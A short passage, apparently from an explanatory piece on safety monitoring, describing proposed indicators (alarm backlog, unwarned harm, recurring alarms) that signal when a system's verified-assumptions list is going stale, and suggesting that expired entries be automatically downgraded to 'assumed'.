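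If staff fall behind, the list fills up with entries that look verified but are out of date. Ratiu and colleagues propose extra indicators to show when the original ones are failing. One detects new alarms that arrive before staff have finished analysing earlier ones, which means the team is overloaded and needs to act at once. Another detects harm that happened without warning, and a third detects alarms that recur after a supposed fix. They haven't yet tested these on a real system. The fictional company could add a simpler indicator by counting the entries past their expiry date, and have software change each of those from "verified" to "assumed" without waiting for the owner.
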